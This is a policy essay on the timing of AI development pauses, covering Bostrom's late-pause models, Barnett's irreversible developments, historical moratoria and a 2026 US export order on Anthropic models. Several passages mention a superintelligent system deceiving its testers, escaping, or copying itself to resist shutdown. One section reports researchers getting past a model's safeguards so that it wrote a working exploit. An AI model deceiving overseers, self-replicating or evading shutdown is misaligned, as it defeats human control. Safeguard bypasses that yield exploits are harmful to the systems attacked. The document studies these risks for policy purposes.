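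Bostrom's comparison of kinds of pause supports the last two rows. A pause by the leading company alone needs no inspectors and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but brings a greater risk of bureaucracy and military work. A tightly enforced international ban could avoid the shift to military work, but Bostrom considers it the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue.

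Waiting for an institution is therefore a good answer to the fear of badly designed rules, but not to the fear of permanence or concentrated power. Addressing those last two fears requires restrictions on the institution itself, such as an expiry date, independent courts and control divided among several governments. Drafters could write these restrictions into a law now or later, so delay helps here only if they use the time to design them.

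### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom also argues that a pause late in development would improve safety more per month than an early one. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before releasing it widely.

His simplest calculation doesn't involve a pause. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

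(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't present this as an acceptable risk. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the possibility of making the system safer first.

In his next model, the risk falls while people wait. About 2.5% of the population dies each year, the death rate that corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the launch date that maximises life expectancy is eight months away. By then the risk has fallen to about 18.6%, and waiting another year would reduce it by less than two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime.

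The argument for a late pause depends on the rate of safety progress changing over time. Bostrom assumes that before superintelligence is possible, researchers reduce the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once they can study the real system and use it to help with the research, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year. After that, the rate returns to 5% or 10% a year, and later drops to 2%.

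Under these assumptions, a system's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 20% to 14% after the first four months of a pause and to about 10.5% after 16 months. Researchers working before the system existed would need six to 13 years to achieve the same reduction. In its first four months, the late pause reduces the risk about ten to twenty times as much per month as an early one.

The best length of pause depends on the danger. If superintelligence becomes possible in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, a risk of 20% today justifies a pause of about nine months at the end of the five years. A risk of 50% justifies about 16 months, and a risk of 95% justifies five years. If the decision-maker in the 20% case could also speed up development, the best choice in the model would be to reach superintelligence immediately and then pause for 16 months. These results assume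 a preference for earlier benefits, some aversion to risk and a life twice as good after superintelligence.

The burst of safety progress is an assumption, though a plausible one, since researchers learn a lot from real systems, and Belrose makes a similar argument about earlier models. But a superintelligent system might hide its faults from the people studying it, and it might be dangerous during the tests. In Bostrom's main model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system inside the laboratory does no harm. He also tries a version in which everyone's risk of death doubles during the pause, and there the best pause is usually shorter. Someone who thinks the system could escape or deceive its testers has a reason to stop before anyone builds it.

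Critics have focused on whose interests the model includes. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that it considers only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want apart from their own long and pleasant lives. Many people care about future generations, and few would accept a large chance of human extinction for a chance to live 1,000 years. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

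The results depend heavily on this choice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the simpler model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual safety progress, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

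Bostrom replied to critics that he was examining one moral view and would not necessarily endorse it overall. His paper also says that the models don't imply any particular policy. But the case for a late pause doesn't depend entirely on that moral view. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept a much longer delay, and would still want part of it to come when safety research is most productive.

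A late pause also requires somebody to recognise the right moment and be able to stop. Alexander describes a similar proposal, the "surgical pause", in which the leading country stops just before AI becomes dangerous and waits for slightly less time than its rivals need to catch up. He accepts that people may not know when that moment has come or how large the lead is. Capability tests may not show when to stop. In a version of Bostrom's model with safety tests, the tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

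The leader's advantage may also be too short to allow a long pause. Bostrom puts it at a few months, so a company that paused alone for 16 months would probably lose its lead long before the pause ended. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. They would need to arrange those inspections before the last months of the race.

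The late pause can be the better choice even if it is far from certain to happen. In the example above, a 16-month pause at the end reduces the risk by about 9.5 percentage points, while an equally long early pause reduces it by 1.3 to 2.6 points. If a government could impose only one of them and was sure it could impose the early one, waiting would be better if the late pause had more than about a 14% to 27% chance of happening, depending on how much the early pause would reduce the risk.

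## Deciding when: how waiting could make limits impossible

A late pause is worth waiting for only if governments can still impose it when the time comes. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, lists fifteen developments that could make a limit much harder or impossible to impose, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett has in mind the kind of limit in the 2025 treaty draft, which he helped to write.

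| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ways to fool chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | None |
| Training thresholds | None | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can sustain itself |
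| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | None |

With enough political effort, governments could find hidden chips and move them to monitored sites. But nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or make researchers forget a better training method.

Geopolitical change could make limits harder to negotiate. Today a deal could start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. That would be harder if more countries developed frontier AI or fewer sided clearly with either power. A war between the United States and China would end negotiations and give both a reason to build more powerful systems.

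The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and a development he rates "reversible" can still have effects that can't be undone. His table shows that eight of the other fourteen developments can lead directly to someone building a dangerous model. One of the eight is a government's refusal to admit inspectors. A new leader can let inspectors in, but can't undo the training of a model that the refusal allowed.

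### Before and after a dangerous model

A frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to watch far more clusters once a dangerous model existed. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would make up about 2,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, or more than 1.2 million clusters of 16.

Most chips are in large data centres, so the real number of small clusters is much lower. But the million or so chips that investigators might never trace could form about 62,000 clusters of 16. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, those chips matter mainly if someone can gather them in one place or use them to train one across many sites, but once such a model has leaked, each cluster could run a copy.

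The worst case on Barnett's list is the release of a dangerous model that can obtain computers, copy itself to them and adapt when people try to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considered extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

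Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one, even if it could not cause such harm itself. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, so some existing models may qualify, depending on how much help counts as "substantial". If they do, it is already too late for governments to do part of the easier task.

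### Why a pause may get harder to win

Some people want to pause when AI reaches human level, because they expect it to be safe until then and useful for safety research afterwards. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that governments would find this harder than pausing as soon as possible. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Because such a system would be worth so much money, companies would lobby hardest against a pause just when it was due.

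Dickens also expects human-level AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research. AI tends to be best at tasks with easily measured results, and gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. If one person with a good model could do the work of a team of specialists, inspectors would also struggle to find secret projects.

Barnett adds that people, businesses and armed forces will come to depend on AI, while investors commit money expecting models to keep improving. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A limit that lets people keep using existing models would reduce opposition from users but not protect investors who had paid for the next generation.

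Diplomacy also takes time. *Stop AI Now*, a LessWrong post, points out that after Washington decided to stop, it would still have to reach an agreement with China and then bring in the rest of the world. The post argues that a last-minute pause works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and until then prevent anyone from removing the means of stopping. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. In the example based on Bostrom's model, a late pause needed a 14% to 27% chance of working to be better than a guaranteed early one.

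So far, though, limits have become politically easier to impose in some ways, as the bills of 2026 show. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Dickens accepts that anger over job losses could outweigh the economic pressure to continue, and hopes it will.

Governments can also move quickly against companies at home. According to Persuasion, the June order on foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models forced the company to disable both. But an order about finished models is weak evidence that a government could halt development as quickly.

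### Whether a limit would create its own institution

An early limit might be the quickest way to get the competent institution that its critics want in place first, because AI companies would have little hope of resuming work until somebody had the authority to let them. The Sanders–Casar bill would work this way, ending its pause only once the new federal regulator was "up and running".

The best evidence for this idea would be a case in which a ban came first, the people it restricted then pushed for an institution to be built, and that institution decided which banned activities could resume. Comparing this case with places that had no ban would help show that the ban made the difference.

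American nuclear power is a discouraging example. In 1976 California stopped licensing new reactors until the federal government had a solution for radioactive waste (California Energy Commission, *Nuclear Power Reactors in California*, 2020). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the condition remains unmet after 50 years. The ban probably hurt the federal government too little to make it act.

Fourteen states adopted restrictions of some kind, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026). Almost half of them have removed their restrictions in the past decade, as demand for electricity has grown. New Jersey now accepts safe storage of waste instead of requiring a permanent waste site, a standard the governor's office said "cannot be met", according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh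 Hitting Pause*. California's legislators considered ending their ban this year but switched to a bill ordering a study, which would be due in July 2027, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026).

A recent limit on biological research had a better result. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and gave its science office 120 days to write a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that September that the office had missed the deadline. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the finished policy on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. The policy bans federal funding for the dangerous work and adds review and reporting requirements for other research.

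This only partly supports the idea that limits create institutions. The order itself required the new policy, the funding agencies already existed, and an earlier oversight policy had been due to take effect the next day. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a new cabinet-level department with staff who could evaluate frontier models.

The bill does avoid California's mistake, because the government that imposed the pause would also be responsible for ending it. AI companies would have a strong reason to press for a working regulator, but lobbying for repeal might be cheaper. A president who opposed the law could also leave the department unstaffed, which would prolong the pause and strengthen the case for repeal.

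Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, hopes a national ban on superintelligence could help create an international one. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he urges Britain to impose its own ban and then build a coalition. He thinks the country's AI Security Institute can't provide enough protection because companies submit to its tests voluntarily.

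Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example of how one country's restraint could influence another's. A country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to race, it has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. A credible first step toward restraint could therefore lead both to hold back, unless one of them doesn't believe in the danger. A British ban would be a weak signal to the United States and China, since neither is mainly racing against Britain, and Google DeepMind could move its work from London to California.

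### An argument that fits any date

Barnett recommends acting early because governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a system is trained, what it will be able to do. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a LessWrong post, warns that people could lose their influence over AI years before obvious signs such as world output doubling in four years.

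All of this was also true in 2023. Miotti's proposal that year would have banned even the use of GPT-4, yet Barnett thinks governments still have an opportunity to act in 2026. Three years of waiting did not remove that opportunity, and people gained much better models in the meantime. A supporter of early action could reasonably answer that surviving those years doesn't show they were safe and that a cautious rule will always produce some false alarms, but the same answer would be just as reasonable in 2030.

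To choose a date, a government needs some estimate of how likely the window is to close in the coming year. If that chance is *h*, losing the option would cost *L*, and a year under the limit costs *B*, then imposing a limit that keeps the window open is worthwhile when

*h* × *L* > *B*.

Losing the option has to be more than ten times as bad as a year under the limit if *h* is 10%, and more than a hundred times as bad if *h* is 1%. We can't tell which value of *h* is closer to the truth just from being uncertain about where the threshold lies.

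Barnett's evidence about trends is more useful here than his point about uncertainty. Companies are trying to automate AI research, developers keep publishing better methods for distributed training, and smaller countries are acquiring more chips. These trends suggest that *h* is higher than it was in 2023, though Barnett doesn't give a number. Scher and colleagues add that large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but could appear as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

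People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone don't need a precise estimate, because they consider *L* enormous, but those who expect smaller harms have good reason to ask for one.

### If an early limit fails

An early limit also has to last until AI is safe to develop, which could take decades. A limit with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty. A collapse could release the compute overhang and leave the least cautious developers in the lead.

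Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that broke away could restart quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

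Scher and colleagues reply that even a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. A failed limit could also leave behind useful resources, such as an inventory of chips and trained inspectors. Whether these benefits would outweigh the overhang depends largely on how much safety research people did during the pause.

Supporters also argue that an early ban could be enforced without a police state. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban today would not have to be very invasive, because frontier AI still needs many specialised chips. In ten years, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development. Matthew Barnett used the same trend to argue against a long limit. An early ban would stay unobtrusive only if it also stopped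 progress in chips and algorithms, and the ban on algorithmic progress is among the hardest parts to enforce.

### Preparing for a limit and imposing one

Peter Barnett recommends steps short of a halt to AI development. He wants governments to locate AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report what their systems can do, and build trust between the United States and China. He expects these steps to cost relatively little and to be useful even if governments decide only to slow or steer development.

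Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), also separate the ability to regulate from the decision to do so. They expect the benefits of advanced AI to outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules. They want governments to hire experts, protect whistleblowers, collect information and test models, but to avoid restrictive regulation for now. They argue for starting immediately mainly because competent institutions take a long time to build. They also object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to restrict when the risks are so uncertain.

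Preparation is easier to justify than a limit because it costs far less. If preparing costs a hundredth as much as a year under a limit and halves the chance that the window for imposing one closes, it is worthwhile even if the yearly risk is only a fiftieth of what would justify the limit. Bullock (2026) concedes that libertarians may still object to preparation because officials given new powers could use them too soon.

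But preparation works best against the developments Barnett considers easiest to reverse. Governments can count chips, improve monitoring and negotiate inspections without forbidding anyone to train a model. Those steps don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or companies from building a dangerous model, both of which he considers almost impossible to reverse. Transparency rules could warn officials that such a model was close, but Barnett says there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return.

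His reasoning therefore supports stronger action than he recommends, at least for people who think the first dangerous model could arrive soon. They have a reason to limit training and some research before the institutions are complete. People who expect that model to be many years away can more easily defend preparation alone, but they still have to explain what evidence would lead governments to act in time.

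Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, supports "building the brakes" and thinks even temporary restraint could help. But he warns that, even while misaligned AI remained a significant risk, using the brakes could do more harm than good if the available options concentrated power or gave authoritarian governments the lead.

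## What past moratoria and a 2026 US order show about acting early

Both sides of the argument about timing cite past cases. Supporters of early action point to the biologists who put off some genetic experiments in 1974, before any regulator had rules for them. Opponents point to a treaty that a superpower signed and secretly broke. To compare the cases, we can ask what each limit covered, which institution existed when it began, who complied, how it ended and what followed.

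### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy.

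No regulator had rules for this work. The letter asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did so in October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the moratorium with a scheme that matched the containment for each experiment to its risk, and kept a few experiments off limits. NIH turned the scheme into rules for its grant holders in June 1976.

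By Berg's own account, scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, but a biologist who broke it would have struggled to publish the result or win another grant. Complying was also easy because the moratorium lasted about seven months, covered a small part of the field and threatened no industry. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, did not open until 1976. When the danger proved smaller than feared, NIH began to relax its rules. James Watson later regretted signing the letter.

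Cambridge, Massachusetts, repeated the sequence on a smaller scale. In July 1976 its council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, then extended the halt while a panel of residents studied the question. In February 1977 the council let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Despite the halt, Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

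The American pause on gain-of-function research began with more institutions in place and took much longer to end. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. NIH already controlled the grants, and a federal biosecurity advisory board had existed for about ten years. NIH stopped 21 projects and later made exceptions for 10 of them.

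The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department finished a procedure for reviewing such research. The resulting committee reviewed only a handful of projects. Private and foreign laboratories could ignore the pause. Despite the new procedure, the White House ordered another halt in 2025.

### Limits between rival governments

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Experts from both blocs had agreed that summer on the outline of a monitoring network with about 170 land stations, but nobody had built it. New data soon showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

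All three kept to the moratorium for almost three years. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union started testing again with almost no warning, and the United States resumed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history.

Testing surged before and after the moratorium. The United States rushed through 37 tests in the seven weeks before it began. Worldwide there were about 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959 and 178 in 1962, more than in any other year. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union must have prepared its 1961 series while its diplomats were still negotiating. This is the closest historical parallel to a compute overhang.

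The treaty of August 1963 lasted because it banned only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, so no inspector had to enter anyone's territory. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

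The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

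In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors around the end of the Cold War, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992. Governments never added an inspectorate to the ban. Negotiators spent years drafting an agreement to create one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

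The history of chemical weapons gives a rough idea of what waiting might have achieved. Around 1970 negotiators separated them from biological weapons and left them for later, largely because a ban on chemical weapons seemed to need verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and provided for inspections, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But during the two-decade wait, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurds. Intrusive inspections may also have become acceptable only because the Cold War ended, which nobody in 1972 could have planned for.

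### Human germline editing

Bans on human germline editing forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, because the child could pass the changes on. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries with such a ban and none that expressly allowed the practice. National medical regulators, not an international body, enforce these bans, and fertility clinics usually need the regulators' approval to operate.

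The one known violation came to light in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, although China's guidelines forbade this. A court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made what he had done a specific crime. Regulators heard about the births from journalists and from He himself, so it is hard to be sure that everyone else has complied.

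The American version shows how a ban can prevent the safety review that might justify lifting it. Since December 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application for a trial of this kind, so the agency can't begin to judge whether the technique is safe. The wording also rules out a treatment that replaces an embryo's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Britain allows that treatment under licence, and it had led to eight births there by 2025. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, which it has done for a decade.

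### The order of 12 June 2026

The latest case of a government acting before it had an institution concerned two AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers could use the framework to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

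A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

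The two sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic refused to act. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

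A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

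The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. The company has an interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no written record of its own analysis.

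It is much harder to judge whether Anthropic was slow to respond, because both accounts rely on people's descriptions of private phone calls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

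### The legal basis and the return of access

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said they also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

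Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order applied the same licence requirement to every foreigner in the world, including people in countries such as Canada.

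Using a model is also unlikely to count as exporting it. A user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, while the model stays where it is. BIS advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

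Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a weak argument that access should count as an export because a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities through distillation. Experts can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought its authority "plausible" because the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify.

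Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later, the government began to ease the controls. A second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the first letter.

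Anthropic had by then trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them.

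### Harms from a tool built for another purpose

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, so the order sorted people by nationality. But the stated danger was hacking, which Americans can also do, and the order's terms left every American free to use a model that the government considered a cyberweapon. In practice, the order cut off everyone, including people who were using the model to protect hospitals or write tax software.

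The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, who, as Rozenshtein pointed out, might include some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The employees had to wait two weeks for an exemption. CEPA notes that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt cyber defenders, because organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it.

Customers had to work out what the order meant for them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to identify every internal tool that might pass a foreign colleague's request to one of the models. Legion told the court that losing access was threatening its survival.

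A licence requirement is also a blunt remedy. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes milder ones. A developer could repair a narrow flaw and monitor for abuse, or restrict who can use the model while it works on a larger flaw, and the government would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. Lutnick's letter included no intermediate steps like these. It also had no end date and would have stayed in force until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

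The letter was private and gave no reasons, so other developers could not learn from it how much risk would bring the same treatment. The secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to stop it from using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw the order as further punishment. The government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar abilities. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like other developers.

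Any sudden American ban would have had other drawbacks. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and foreign companies to develop alternatives, as happened with encryption and commercial satellites. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download, but less of one for models that run only on computers their developer controls or rents, as Anthropic showed by switching off both of its models within hours.

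### What rules followed

The order changed how companies release models more than it changed the law. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners on 26 June. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they don't follow the voluntary process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that developers need the government's permission to release a frontier model.

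Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the large companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

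Five weeks later, Axios' second *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no public standard for reporting incidents. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, but its announcement (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as being about advanced chips and servers and does not mention access to models.

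The shutdown doesn't appear to have produced this framework, because the executive order had set the deadline ten days before Lutnick's letter. The framework is therefore not good evidence that early limits create their own institutions. The shutdown probably did make companies more willing to cooperate, and it led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to start drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws. But CAISI, the nearest thing to a federal evaluator, had only about 30 staff in July and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, by Rasser's count.

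### The cases side by side

| Case | What it limited | Institution at the start | Who complied | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | NIH as funder, but no rules | Apparently everyone | Scientists agreed on safeguards after seven months | NIH rules, then gradual relaxation |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | None | Three powers, but not France | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A record number of tests in 1962 |
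| Test ban treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | None, but countries could detect tests from outside | Members, but not France or China | Still in force | Over a thousand underground tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A class of weapons | No inspectors | The United States, but not the Soviet Union | Still in force | A secret Soviet programme; still no inspectors |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Federal money for some virus research | NIH and an advisory board | Federally funded laboratories | A review procedure replaced it | Few reviews, and another halt in 2025 |
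| Germline editing bans | Pregnancies from edited embryos | National medical regulators | Nearly everyone, as far as anyone knows | Still in force | One prosecution, and tougher Chinese law |
| US order, June 2026 | Foreign access to two AI models | An export control agency and a small evaluator | Anthropic | Commerce lifted it after 18 days | A voluntary framework that officials keep secret |

These cases are all well known, so they are a poor guide to how often moratoria work. Historians write about restraint that succeeded or collapsed dramatically, and few people remember calls for restraint that everybody ignored. The 2023 open letter on AI might also have been forgotten if AI had become less important. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When they tried to renew the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not sign,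 and in the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since nobody keeps a list of dangerous projects that researchers quietly dropped. Much of what people know about the 1974 moratorium comes from the scientists who organised it. These seven cases can show that something is possible, and sometimes why it happened, but we can't calculate a success rate from them.

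### How far each case carries over to AI

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging case, but AI differs from it most in how much money is at stake. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of research on a technique that had no products. A company as valuable as Anthropic has far more reason to fight a ban or evade it. Only a few organisations train frontier models, which helps, but private investors pay for most of the work, so a government can't stop it by withholding grants. For the same reason, the gain-of-function pause, which covered 21 projects with one main funder, is a limited guide to AI.

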